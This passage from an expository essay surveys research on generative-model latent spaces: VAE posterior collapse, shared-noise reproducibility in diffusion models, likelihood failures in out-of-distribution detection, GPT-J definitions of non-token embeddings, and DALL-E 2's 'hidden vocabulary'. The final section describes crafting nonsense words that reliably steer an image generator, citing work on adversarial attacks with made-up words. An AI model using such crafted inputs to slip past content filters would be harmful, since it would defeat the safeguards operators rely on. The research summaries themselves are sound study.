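average of KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) + *I*(*x*;*z*).

The first part is the mismatch that produces holes, and the second is the mutual information between images and latent vectors. Training penalises both parts, and both are zero if the encoder returns the prior for every image. This is posterior collapse, the failure described in the first section. It leaves no holes, but the latent vector then carries no information about the image.

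Zhang, Bai and colleagues observed the trade-off in text models. Their standard autoencoders had no holes but had collapsed, leaving the latent vectors uninformative. Several popular remedies made the vectors informative again but opened holes. A good match between prior and aggregate posterior is therefore not evidence that the latent vectors carry information.

The samples don't reveal the collapse either. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, give a small model in which one can calculate everything. Simplified slightly, it produces a number

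*x* = *θz* + *noise*,

where *z* is standard Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 − *θ*². The variance of *x* is *θ*² + (1 − *θ*²) = 1 whatever the value of *θ*, so every version of the model produces exactly the same distribution of outputs. The mutual information between latent and output is

*I*(*x*;*z*) = −½ log₂(1 − *θ*²).

The latent carries 2 bits when *θ*² = 15/16, 1 bit when *θ*² = 3/4, and none when *θ* = 0. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell these versions apart, however many outputs they collected. They would have to fix *z* and run the decoder repeatedly. When *θ* = 0, the outputs vary as much with *z* fixed as they do when *z* changes.

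All these versions fit the data perfectly, so better optimisation wouldn't necessarily prevent the collapse. Yacoby and colleagues conclude that it can occur even at the best possible value of the training objective.

Large models can do the same thing if the decoder is powerful enough to model the data by itself. In a collapsed text model, the decoder produces fluent sentences using its weights and random sampling of each token. If it ignores the latent vector completely, greedy decoding removes the only remaining source of variety, so the model produces the same sentence for every vector.

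Vectors from a hole often produce visibly damaged output, so a user may notice the problem. Users can't detect a collapsed model by how realistic its samples look, because they can be as realistic as those of a model that uses its latent.

### The same noise in different diffusion models

Diffusion models avoid prior holes by design. Their training adds Gaussian noise to each image until nothing of it remains, so the noisiest latent has the same distribution as the prior. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker note that the latents generally have no semantic meaning and become less informative about the image as the noise increases. At the final noise level, the mutual information between a training image and its latent is essentially zero, as in posterior collapse.

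In fact the pictures are often nearly identical. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. They started each pair from the same 10,000 noise samples and used deterministic samplers, which add no further randomness on the way to the picture. To measure similarity, they used SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The reproducibility score is

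*P*(SSCD similarity > 0.6),

estimated over the 10,000 pairs of pictures. Even the least similar pair of models scored about 0.7, so the same noise produced closely matching pictures about 70% of the time. A cruder test gave a similar result. For the least similar pair of models, the average difference in pixel brightness was below 15, on a scale from 0 to 255, in 68% of cases.

Some of the models used convolutional networks called U-Nets, and others used transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Some were trained on images, and others were trained to imitate an existing diffusion model. They also used different samplers and ways of adding noise, though Zhang, Zhou and colleagues rescaled the starting noise to suit each model.

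A diffusion model learns a quantity called the score. For a noisy image *x_t* at noise level *t*, the score is the gradient of log *p_t*(*x_t*), which points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest. The score depends only on the data distribution and the noise schedule. A deterministic sampler follows the score step by step, so two models that have learned the correct score must take the same path from the same noise.

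To see the role of the data, suppose a one-dimensional dataset contains only the numbers −1 and +1, in equal proportions. An ideal deterministic sampler starts from Gaussian noise and keeps the starting points in order, because paths can't cross on a line. The lower half of the starting points therefore ends at −1 and the upper half at +1, so a starting value of −0.3 leads to −1.

If only a quarter of the dataset's numbers were −1, a starting value of −0.3 would lead to +1 instead, because the lowest quarter of Gaussian draws lies below −0.67. Every well-trained model would give the same answer for a given dataset. But the starting value is the same for both datasets and contains no information about either.

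With very little training data the mapping amounts to a lookup. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues derive the ideal score for a finite training set *y*₁, …, *y_N*. In it, the best guess at the clean image is a weighted average

Σ_*i* *w_i y_i*,

where the weights *w_i* sum to 1 and are largest for the training images closest to the current noisy one. As the noise decreases, one weight approaches 1 and the sampler usually ends at a copy of a training image. Models with enough capacity for a small dataset came close to this ideal, so they agreed with each other because they had memorised the same pictures.

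As the training set grows, agreement first falls and then rises again, and the models start to produce pictures that aren't copies of training images. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues believe that the models are then learning the distribution behind the training images. To test this, they trained a second model on samples from a finished one. The two models' agreement score was 0.80. The second model had received only the pictures, without the noise that produced them, so it recovered the pairing of noise and picture from the distribution alone.

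### Models that share no training images

Models trained on the same photographs might produce similar images because of peculiarities of those photographs. To rule this out, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, divided a dataset into non-overlapping subsets and trained a separate denoiser on each. With enough images in each subset, the denoisers learned nearly the same score and produced high-quality pictures that were distinct from the training images. If two such models turn the same noise into the same face, that face must reflect regularities shared by both training sets, because the sets have no photograph in common that both models could have copied.

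Later work limits the finding. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity faces. The models agreed when they started from heavy noise but diverged when they started from images with only a little noise added. Models trained on smaller sets diverged more, and they did so at every noise level. The models seem to share the large-scale structure of the distribution but to behave differently near finished images, depending on which photographs they were trained on.

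Some samplers also inject new noise at every step, and this noise affects the picture. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that two models using such samplers produce consistently similar pictures if they share the injected sequence, but show no similarity if they don't. The agreement held even when each model was trained on 500 images, far fewer than the earlier work on separate subsets suggested were needed. For these samplers, the starting noise is therefore only a small part of the input that determines the picture.

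Architecture matters more than the results on CIFAR-10 implied. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) describes several models with slightly different U-Nets, trained on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and run from the same noise. Some produced copies of training images and others produced new faces. A thousand images may be too few for models to learn the underlying distribution but too many for every model to memorise, in which case the design of the network would have more influence. This would reconcile the two results, but testing it would require an experiment that varies architecture and dataset size together.

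*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes the agreement mathematically, and it too describes it as missing from autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had found little agreement in either family, and took this to mean that these models fail to capture the data distribution.

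GAN training doesn't determine which picture goes with which latent vector. If *G* is a perfect generator and *R* rotates the latent space, then *G*(*Rz*) is also perfect, because rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution of latent vectors unchanged. The two generators produce the same distribution of pictures but pair them with different vectors. In a diffusion model, the score and a deterministic sampler fix the pairing.

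### An arbitrary address

The starting noise determines which picture an image generator produces, through a mapping that depends on the training data. Models that have learned the same mapping produce the same picture from the same noise. As with a normalising flow, someone with access to the model can run a deterministic sampler backwards from the picture and recover the noise, at least approximately, but nobody encoded the picture in that noise.

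If two laboratories feed the same noise to their own models and get the same woman's face, the match is better explained by the distribution of faces common to both models than by the face being information about the noise. The match is easy to misread because, in most sciences, independent replication makes it more likely that a result is about the object of study.

The face is evidence about which features go together in the training data, here photographs of celebrities. If it is a memorised copy, it may expose a particular photograph. A model trained on a different dataset would have turned the same noise into a different picture. The same caution applies when a brain recording steers a diffusion model, since the model can produce a convincing picture from its training alone.

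The agreement may also weaken when the inputs are unusual. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of images, a task that adds corrections to every sampling step. Outputs were still similar among U-Nets and among transformers, but much less similar between the two types. The researchers conjectured that one reason is that the corrections push the intermediate images out of distribution, where the training data no longer determine the score. If so, the output there depends more on the architecture.

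Another of their experiments suggests that different models can produce similar results from some unusual inputs. They chose three noise samples, laid a grid of 10,000 points across the plane through them, and generated an image from each point. Three models divided the plane into regions in much the same way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a normal noise sample has a norm of about 55, but the norm is only about 32 at the centre of the triangle formed by the three samples, and the grid formula doesn't correct for this. The models therefore produced similar results even from inputs that should almost never occur in normal use, so similar results aren't a reliable sign that an input was ordinary.

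### Why likelihood fails to flag unfamiliar images

Some generative models can assign a probability density to any image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that rejecting images with low density could fail badly as a way to screen out unfamiliar images. They trained models on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images.

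Glow, a normalising flow, trained on CIFAR-10, needed about 3.5 bits per value to encode CIFAR-10 images and about 2.4 to encode images of house numbers, a difference of more than 3,000 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. It therefore assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images it was trained on. Models trained on house numbers assigned CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

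A model far simpler than Glow shows how this can happen. Suppose it treats every value in an image as an independent Gaussian with variance *σ*², which matches its training data. New images have the same mean but a smaller variance *τ*². The average log density per value is

−½ log(2π*σ*²) − *τ*²/(2*σ*²).

For the training data, *τ*² = *σ*² and the last term is −½. If the new images have half the variance, the term is −¼. Their average log density is then higher by a quarter of a nat per value, or 768 nats over the whole image, only because their values stay closer to the average. A model of the low-variance images would give the higher-variance images a much lower density than its own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues observed this asymmetry. They made a similar argument for a simplified flow and confirmed that reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood.

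Because of the thin shell, samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost never land near its densest point, so a high density doesn't mean that an input is typical. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing for typicality instead. Their test compares the average of −log *p*(*x*) over a batch of inputs with the model's entropy, and rejects the batch if its likelihood is too low or too high. In the Gaussian example, ordinary images vary by about 39 nats around the expected value, so an excess of 768 nats would be obvious.

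An input can have the expected likelihood and still be strange. A latent vector whose 512 entries are all exactly 1 has a norm of √512, which puts it in the middle of the shell where random draws concentrate. A test based on density would accept it, although random draws look nothing like it. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) criticises the typical set as an arbitrary choice, partly for this reason. It also argues that typical sets don't explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign high density to house numbers. The two kinds of image hardly overlap, so a perfect model of the photographs should give house numbers almost no density. The paper instead attributes the failure to errors in the learned densities, and even a small error can cause it.

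That account of the house numbers is convincing, but correct densities wouldn't solve the problem in general. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that density depends on how the data are represented. Replacing any continuous measurement with its percentile loses no information but makes the density the same everywhere, so an input that was improbable on the original scale now has the same density as any other.

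Most later methods combined likelihood with another quantity. Ren and colleagues (2019) divided it by the likelihood under a second model that captured mainly background statistics. Serrà and colleagues (2019) corrected for how much an ordinary compression program could shrink the image, since simple images tend to receive high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues (2024) added an estimate of the number of directions in which the model's samples vary around the input. A thin enough region can have a very high density but contain almost no probability, which would explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers.

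These corrections worked on many of the standard dataset pairs, including the house numbers, but each relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no detector can guarantee better results than chance against every possible source of unfamiliar data, so some such assumption is unavoidable. A detector that performs well on house numbers may still accept a random vector or a nonsense image as familiar.

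## Definitions elicited for points that belong to no word

A researcher can ask a language model for a definition without supplying a word, either by leaving the quotation marks empty or by inserting a vector that belongs to no token. Matthew Watkins, who posts as mwatkins, tried inserting vectors with GPT-J in late 2023. The model's 50,257 token embeddings lie in a 4,096-dimensional space that is almost entirely empty. He chose random points in that space (non-token embeddings) and prompted the model to define them.

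He came to the question while studying spelling. He had found a direction in embedding space that encodes whether a token begins with H, and he subtracted larger and larger multiples of it from the embedding of "hatred". At first GPT-J still defined the result as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". After a larger subtraction it gave "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The definitions of other words degraded in much the same way, and random directions worked as well as the spelling ones. The effect seemed to depend on the distance between the altered vector and the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings.

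### The survey of GPT-J

Watkins picked a distance, drew a random direction and moved that far from the centroid. He then put the resulting vector where the word's embedding would go in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", which he later changed to "would be". Everything else in the prompt was ordinary text. He sampled 100 points at each of 112 distances, from very close to the centroid to thousands of times farther out than any token. (He gives the total as 6,000 definitions, although these figures would make 11,200.)

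| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group" |
| About 1, where most tokens lie | Members of groups, people with authority, states of being, the ability to do something |
| 1 to 5 | Religious orders, royalty, holes, animals and, farther out, plants |
| 5 to 10 | The greatest variety, with many small, round, flat or pointed things made of metal, wood or cloth |
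| Above 500 | Members of a group with some common characteristic |

Some of the definitions are oddly specific, such as people who don't belong to the Church of England, members of the British royal family, and "a small flat round yellowish-white piece of metal". Watkins chose the themes himself by reading the outputs and drawing up lists of keywords, then counted matches. The themes overlap, since any definition containing "member" counted towards group membership, even if it described people who are not members.

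He later elicited definitions for 1,000 random points in the shell between 0.9 and 1.1, where about 95% of tokens lie. He calls such points "nokens", a term for non-token embeddings that he took from another writer, Hoagy. In *1000 random noken definitions*, 62.9% of the definitions concern membership, 13.4% concern being able to do something, 10.5% begin with something like "to make", and 6.9% describe states of being. A random point among the tokens therefore almost never gets a definition like that of an ordinary noun.

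Watkins wrote that the pattern looked like a primitive ontology, arranged in layers around the centroid. He called it bizarre, offered no explanation and asked for suggestions. When a commenter questioned the word "ontology", he replied that he meant a structure of concepts organised by their relationships. The definitions rarely mentioned modern technology and reminded him of a small child's picture book.

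### Paths from one word to another

In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins chose ten tokens that GPT-J could define, including "broccoli", "London" and "DNA", and followed a straight line from the centroid through each one, out to a distance of 1,000.

The embedding of "broccoli" is at a distance of about 1. On that line, GPT-J described a vegetable or a plant at every point tested between 0.53 and 145. Just below that range it described a member of the British royal family, and just above it a member of a group with common attitudes and beliefs. On the other lines, definitions related to the word typically began between 0.47 and 0.64 and changed to definitions about groups of people between about 125 and 230. The related definitions weren't always good. For example, shortly before the change to groups of people on the "DNA" line, GPT-J described a silk thread used in embroidery.

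He also moved in a straight line from each token to each of the others. The definition usually switched near the middle, and when he zoomed in on several pairs he found a hard border. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the scores can put a different token on top, so the definition can change abruptly, whereas one generated face changes gradually into another. Sometimes the definition at the border belonged to neither word. Halfway from "purple" to "radio" it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The definitions at a few points seemed to reflect both words. One between "purple" and "trumpet" described a showy flower with a trumpet-shaped, red or purple corolla.

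In another experiment, Watkins added random noise to the ten words' embeddings. Traces of the original definitions persisted even when the noise vector was more than four times as long as the distance from the centroid to the token. When he rescaled the noisy vectors to be as far from the centroid as the original token, almost nothing of the definition remained beyond a distance of about 1 from the token.

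### Geometry explains the shells

Watkins first described the tokens as lying where two shells intersect, one with a radius of about 2 around the origin (the point where all coordinates are zero) and one with a radius of about 1 around the centroid. He pictured the intersection as a kind of doughnut. In the comments on his post, Leo Gao showed that a single Gaussian cloud centred away from the origin has both shells.

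Gao's example had 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1 and mean 3 in every coordinate. By the same argument as for latent vectors, distances from the mean concentrate near √1000 ≈ 32. The average squared coordinate is 1 + 3² = 10, so across 1,000 dimensions, distances from the origin concentrate near √10,000 = 100. Another commenter added that the points would form a shell around any reference point, and Watkins accepted this.

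His measurements are consistent with this. GPT-J's centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and its tokens are about 1 from the centroid. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If these two displacements are perpendicular, the tokens should be √(1.718² + 1²) ≈ 1.99 from the origin, close to the distance of about 2 that he measured.

Geometry doesn't explain why the centroid is so far from the origin, a distance that Dmitry Vaintrob found unexpected in the same thread. Another commenter suggested that the centroid shifts towards parts of the space where the language has many words with similar meanings. Geometry also doesn't explain why GPT-J prints sentences about groups or holes, because a Gaussian distribution of points doesn't specify any text.

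### Layer normalisation and distance

Several commenters suspected layer normalisation, the step that rescales each vector before the main calculations in a layer. Write a non-token embedding as

*x* = *c* + *r u*,

where *c* is the centroid, *r* is the distance from it and *u* is a direction of length 1. Since *c* and *u* are nearly perpendicular, the length of *x* is about √(1.718² + *r*²). If we ignore the subtraction of the mean and the learned constants, normalisation gives

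LN(*x*) ≈ 64 (*c* + *r u*) / √(1.718² + *r*²).

The part of this vector that distinguishes one point from another is the part along *u*. As a fraction of the total length it is

*s* = *r* / √(1.718² + *r*²),

which is 0.06 at a distance of 0.1, 0.28 at 0.5, 0.50 at 1, 0.95 at 5 and 0.99 at 10. Very near the centroid, every point therefore gives the first layer almost the same vector. Far from the centroid, that vector depends on the direction but hardly at all on the distance. The variety that surprised Watkins at distances of 5 to 10 is less puzzling on this account, because points there differ much more after normalisation than points among the tokens do.

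This doesn't yet explain why definitions become generic again beyond 500, where the directions are as different as ever. The reason may lie in how the network combines its layers. Each layer reads a normalised copy of the vector at a position, but it adds its result to the original, which keeps its full length. If *h* is everything that earlier layers have added, a later layer receives approximately

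LN(*x* + *h*) ≈ 64 (*u* + *h*/*r*)

when *r* is very large. The layers compute *h* from normalised vectors, so *h* doesn't grow with *r*. Going from a distance of 10 to 10,000 makes its contribution a thousand times smaller.

A commenter on *Mapping the semantic void II* suggested that an early attention head may add a marker at the position of the word to be defined, which a later head uses to fetch the word's meaning. If a huge embedding swamps the marker, the later head can't detect it, and the model completes the sentence as though there were no word. The commenter called this vaguely plausible but hadn't checked it, and nobody in these threads reports having checked it since.

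Some of Watkins's results still support the account. "Broccoli" kept its meaning while its distance from the centroid increased more than 250-fold, which is easier to explain if the network discards most of the information about length. The value of *s* at which words lose their definitions is also fairly consistent. On the lines out from the centroid, definitions appeared at distances of 0.47 to 0.64, where *s* is between 0.26 and 0.35. Halfway between two tokens, where some pairs gave a definition that fitted neither word, the fraction belonging to each is about 0.27. In the rescaled noise experiment, a point at a distance of 1 from its token retains a fraction of about 0.25. The agreement is rough, since traces persisted down to about 0.2 when he didn't rescale. He also designed none of these experiments to measure this value.

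The best evidence comes from a remark about the origin. GPT-J defines the origin as a member of a group, but random points only 0.05 away gave the kind of variety Watkins saw at a distance of 1.7 from the centroid. Without normalisation, a vector of length 0.05 should have almost the same effect as zero, because real embeddings are about 40 times as long. Normalisation enlarges the short vector several hundredfold, so its random direction affects all later computation.

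### What the empty string rules out

Watkins initially found the normalisation argument plausible but changed his mind after prompting GPT-J with empty quotation marks. That prompt consists of a few ordinary tokens, yet the output again described a member of a group. He concluded in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) that the result rules out any central role for layer normalisation.

The empty-string experiment shows that the themes don't depend on unusual vectors, since GPT-J writes about members of groups even when every embedding appeared in its training. But the experiment doesn't vary distance, so it can't rule out that normalisation contributes to the effect of distance. It tests what the model writes when the prompt contains no word, not the distance at which the model stops detecting a usable one.

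The two explanations are compatible. If extreme distances remove the word, the definitions there should resemble the one for the empty string. In the later post, GPT-J defined the empty string as a person in "a group of people who share a common characteristic or trait". It gave the same definition word for word at distances of 140 to 214 on the line through "transistor".

Glitch tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", belong to the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in training, so their embeddings probably moved little from their random starting points. Watkins couldn't insert vectors into GPT-3, whose weights are private, so he asked it to define these tokens instead. Ten of the eleven results he lists describe a person, often one who doesn't belong to some religion or group, and the other describes a small, usually round ornament. He took this as a sign that the tokens lie at unusual distances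 from GPT-3's centroid, but the same results would follow if the model had never learned what the tokens mean, wherever they lie.

### Sixteen models

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extends the survey from GPT-J to fifteen more base models: two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. For each model, Watkins sampled 50 points at each of about 15 distances, adjusting the range of distances where necessary. The adjustment matters because the average token is 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral and 3.39 in GPT-2 small, so a distance of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in both.

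Definitions about group membership appeared in every model family, and some recurred word for word. "A person who is not a member of the Church of England" appeared in ten of the sixteen models, the version about the clergy in nine, and the version about the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in eight. These counts include any model that produced the sentence at least once in its roughly 750 definitions, so they measure how many models produced it, not how often. Other details appeared in only one model, such as the Church of Scientology, which GPT-2 XL mentioned 20 times.

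Far from the centroid, most models returned to generic groups, but GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray punctuation. The swamped-marker account predicts that the model will lose the word, but not which of these results will follow.

Watkins lists empty-string definitions from thirteen of the sixteen models, all describing a person who is or isn't a member of something. He presents them as examples of that theme, so the other three models may have returned something else. The definitions from Pythia 2.8B and 12B describe someone who isn't a Mormon. At temperature 0, the GPT-4 base model gave "a person who is not a member of the clergy". This differs from GPT-J's definition, although Watkins had relayed in an earlier comment that the two were identical. The definition therefore carries some information about which model produced it.

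Agreement among the sixteen models is weaker evidence than sixteen independent observations would be, because their training data overlap or are similar. GPT-J and all seven Pythia models learned from versions of the same collection, the Pile, and every model on the list learned mainly from English text gathered online. As with diffusion models that turn the same noise into the same face, the agreement is good evidence of a regularity in the training data, but it isn't independent evidence about the points. Each model has its own embedding space, so the points in one model don't correspond to those in another.

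### How a vague beginning leads to a particular church

A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* attributed the strange details to low temperature, because a series of probable words can end in the name of a particular organisation. For example, "Church" and "Communist Party" are obvious continuations of "member of the", and few names are likely to follow "the Church of".

Watkins gave the GPT-4 base model the beginning of the definition, up to "not a member of the Church", and sampled completions at temperature 0.5. More than 30% were "of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", and almost all the others were "of England". This suggests that most of the surprising detail enters at one branching point, where the model has two likely continuations. The Mormon completions disappeared when he replaced double quotation marks with single ones.

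The commenter predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a much more representative set of definitions, but nobody in the thread reports trying it. Watkins sampled the GPT-4 base model at 0.33 and 0.5, with an empty string, and still got small round objects, holes and people outside religious groups. The themes are therefore not confined to greedy decoding, though these temperatures still favour the leading candidates more than temperature 1 does. If one token is twice as probable as another, it becomes four times as probable at 0.5 and about eight times at 0.33. Watkins also drew trees of the most probable continuations, which show some of what greedy decoding leaves out. The favoured style of definition in those trees was to describe something as an instance of a class.

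Another commenter tried to explain self-contradictory definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing", which appeared in several models. The model begins with a common pattern, an object that lacks some property, and an attention head looks back at the word to find out which property. It finds nothing useful, so a simpler habit of repeating recent words takes over. The commenter proposed three tests:

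- Suppress attention to the first "thing" when the model is about to choose the property. A sensible property should then appear.
- Read off the most probable token at each layer. The repeated word should win at an early layer.
- Put a real word in the prompt. The model should then settle on its answer at a later layer.

These tests could distinguish a missing word from one that the model represents in a strange way, but they remained proposals.

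### Dictionary prompts and dictionary text

Watkins tested the wording of the prompt by running GPT-J with "According to the dictionary, '…' means" and with a version naming the Oxford English Dictionary, 50 times at each of 18 distances from the centroid. At distances of about 1.5 and beyond, many familiar definitions returned almost word for word. Near the centroid, the results changed completely. At a distance of 0.1, the first version gave "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time, and the Oxford version gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95% of the time.

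Replacing "a typical definition of" with "means" changed the output from a definition of a kind of person to a definition of a verb, even though the vectors came from the same place. This is a serious problem for the idea that the centroid stands for non-membership of a group. The GPT-4 base model was similarly sensitive to the wording of the prompt when given the empty string. At temperature 0, most of the templates Watkins lists gave the sentence about the clergy, but "According to Webster's Dictionary" gave "to make a hole in the ground by digging".

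All these prompts ask for a definition. A commenter on the original post suggested placing the vector in a story instead, as something a character sees, but the thread contains no results. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much of the supposed ontology is just the style of dictionaries. Lexicographers use words such as "small", "round" and "piece of" to describe unfamiliar objects. Some of the text behind the style also seems to be old, since one GPT-J definition refers to "the present king, George III", who died in 1820.

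The religious sentences may have the same source. Watkins doubted that training data could explain them, because there are far more Roman Catholics than Anglicans and the models hardly ever mentioned Catholics. He also saw mentions of several communist parties but none of Democrats or Republicans. But the relevant frequency is how often a phrase completes a definition, not how often people write about the organisation. English has a word for someone who isn't in the clergy ("layman"), and words that can mean someone outside the Church of England ("Nonconformist") or someone who isn't a Jew or, in Mormon usage, isn't a Mormon ("Gentile"). It has no common word for someone who isn't a Democrat. A search of the training text could test this explanation. It doesn't account for the communist parties, which the commenter who blamed low temperature attributed to the language of McCarthyism.

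The same commenter linked the Mormon sentences to a campaign that the church began in 2018 to promote its full name. The campaign can't be the full explanation, because both GPT-2 models produced the sentence and their training text dates from before 2018.

A further comment reports that cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on text written by another model, defined the empty string as "the set of all functions from X to Y". That sounds like a textbook rather than a dictionary, as one would expect if the definition reflects the training text. But this is a single completion from one model, and an experiment that changed only the training data would be much more convincing.

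### The sexual themes

The February 2024 post *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology* drew the most attention outside machine learning. Sexual and procreative themes were prominent in a tree of probable definitions that Watkins had drawn for GPT-J's centroid, and he singled out "a man's penis". He also described a random point at a distance of 5 that GPT-J defined as a woman who is a virgin when she marries. Around it he found an unusual concentration of definitions about making holes and about the sexual degradation of women.

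Psychoanalysts in Brazil discussed the post on Twitter. *Breaking News* (2024), a blog post with the half-serious subtitle "Psychoanalysis Is Falsifiable!", connected the original post with Freud and with Jacques Lacan, the French psychoanalyst who reinterpreted him. On this reading, GPT-J's other definitions are relative to one meaning, the penis.

A commenter there objected that the centroid is an average of vectors, not of meanings, and that every token counts equally in it, so a fragment of computer code has as much weight as "the" or "mother". The commenter also considered the path through the tree cherry-picked, because greedy decoding at the centroid gives a person who isn't a member of a group, and the sexual definition appears only on other branches. Readers of the original post suggested that people refer to sex with vague words, and almost any noun can serve as a euphemism, so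 a model might give some probability to a sexual meaning whenever a word is unclear. Someone suggested repeating the analysis with a centroid of whole words, but this too was only a proposal.

The cluster at a distance of 5 may reflect selection. One commenter asked how many other points Watkins had sampled without finding anything so striking. He replied that he had run hundreds of these experiments and had seen holes everywhere in small numbers, but never so concentrated. Among hundreds of points, one is bound to be the most extreme, and its theme is likely to be one that already occurs everywhere. Watkins's own work on neighbourhoods also shows that points within about 0.1 of each other usually get identical definitions, so we should expect a cluster around any point and can't count the neighbouring definitions as independent confirmations. To show that holes and sexual degradation are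 associated in the model, he would need to compare how often they occur together across randomly chosen neighbourhoods.

### What the definitions identify

With greedy decoding and a fixed prompt, the point determines the definition, so the information the definition carries about the point equals the entropy of the definitions. In the sample of 1,000 points among the tokens, the four main themes and a fifth category for everything else have an entropy of about 1.7 bits, so knowing the theme narrows down the point very little. The exact wording carries somewhat more information, and a mention of plants suggests that the point is at least 2.4 from the centroid. The definition at the centroid itself never varies, so it carries no information.

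The definition of a point on the line through "broccoli" is more useful because it identifies the word that shaped the vector. A random point has no such word. Nobody has used the point to mean anything, and training never placed a token there, so the definition "a small round hole" is neither correct nor incorrect.

The definitions mainly show what the models write when asked for a definition but given nothing to define. The unusual vectors are mostly unnecessary for showing this, since the empty string produces the same themes with less room for error. The request still shapes the result. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou used prompts that named no topic or task and found that each family of models had its own preferences, such as programming and mathematics for GPT-OSS and literary text for Llama. Watkins's models look more alike, at least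 partly because he asked all of them for a dictionary definition.

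## What models do with nonsense prompts

Watkins needed a copy of GPT-J's weights to insert vectors that belong to no word, but anyone can type a nonsense string. What the output shows depends on how the string was chosen. If a researcher draws strings at random and reports every result, the outputs show how a model usually responds to nonsense. A string found by accident, and remembered because its outputs look meaningful, may be one lucky case among many forgotten failures. Researchers can also run an algorithm that adjusts a string until the model returns an output they picked in advance. This proves that such a string exists but reveals little about how the model responds to nonsense in general.

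### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, produced detailed pictures, but the text in them was garbled. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) prompted it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used the garbled words from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds, so Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their crops. Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced insects and other pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the bird and insect strings with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating insects.

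They concluded that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary. This conclusion combines the claim that certain nonsense strings reliably produce a particular subject with the claim that we can identify those strings from the garbled text in a picture.

The first claim holds up well for the bird string. IFLScience's *Text-to-Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reports that Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who disputed the paper on Twitter, agreed that the string returns birds every time. The most likely reason is how the model splits words. DALL-E 2 processes prompts with CLIP, a network trained to match captions with images. CLIP breaks unfamiliar words into shorter tokens. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested that "Apoploe" evokes birds partly because it shares initial tokens with *Apodidae* and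 *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. This would also fit Daras and Dimakis's conjecture that CLIP gives the string a vector close to the one for "bird".

People proposed this explanation after seeing the birds, and almost any gibberish resembles some Latin word. Millière's own experiments are better evidence because he chose the subject before he made up the word. He merged pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method worked for rabbits, cliffs and aeroplanes. A string didn't need to contain pieces of real words, since the invented place name "Woldenbüchel" produced images of German or Austrian villages. Text that is nonsense to a human reader can therefore still contain clues that a model learned from captions.

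The same nonsense word can produce different subjects in different models. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a smaller generator with different training data. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced birds in DALL-E 2 but houses in DALL-E mini, perhaps because the word looks French and so did the houses.

The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* argues that the subword account is incomplete because removing single characters from the gibberish changes the pictures in specific ways, and because gibberish words don't always combine into coherent scenes. The subword account would predict the first observation, since removing one letter can change how a whole word splits into tokens. The second is stronger evidence against a secret language than against the subword account.

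### What the sceptics tested

The claim that garbled captions reveal the model's vocabulary is much weaker. Bach (2022) argued that DALL-E 2 can't spell consistently, so it produces different "secret words" each time. Daras and Dimakis had also asked for two whales talking about food. They read the caption as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced images of seafood when used as a prompt. Hilton repeated the experiment and got "Evve waeles", which he took for either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He thought Daras and Dimakis had been lucky.

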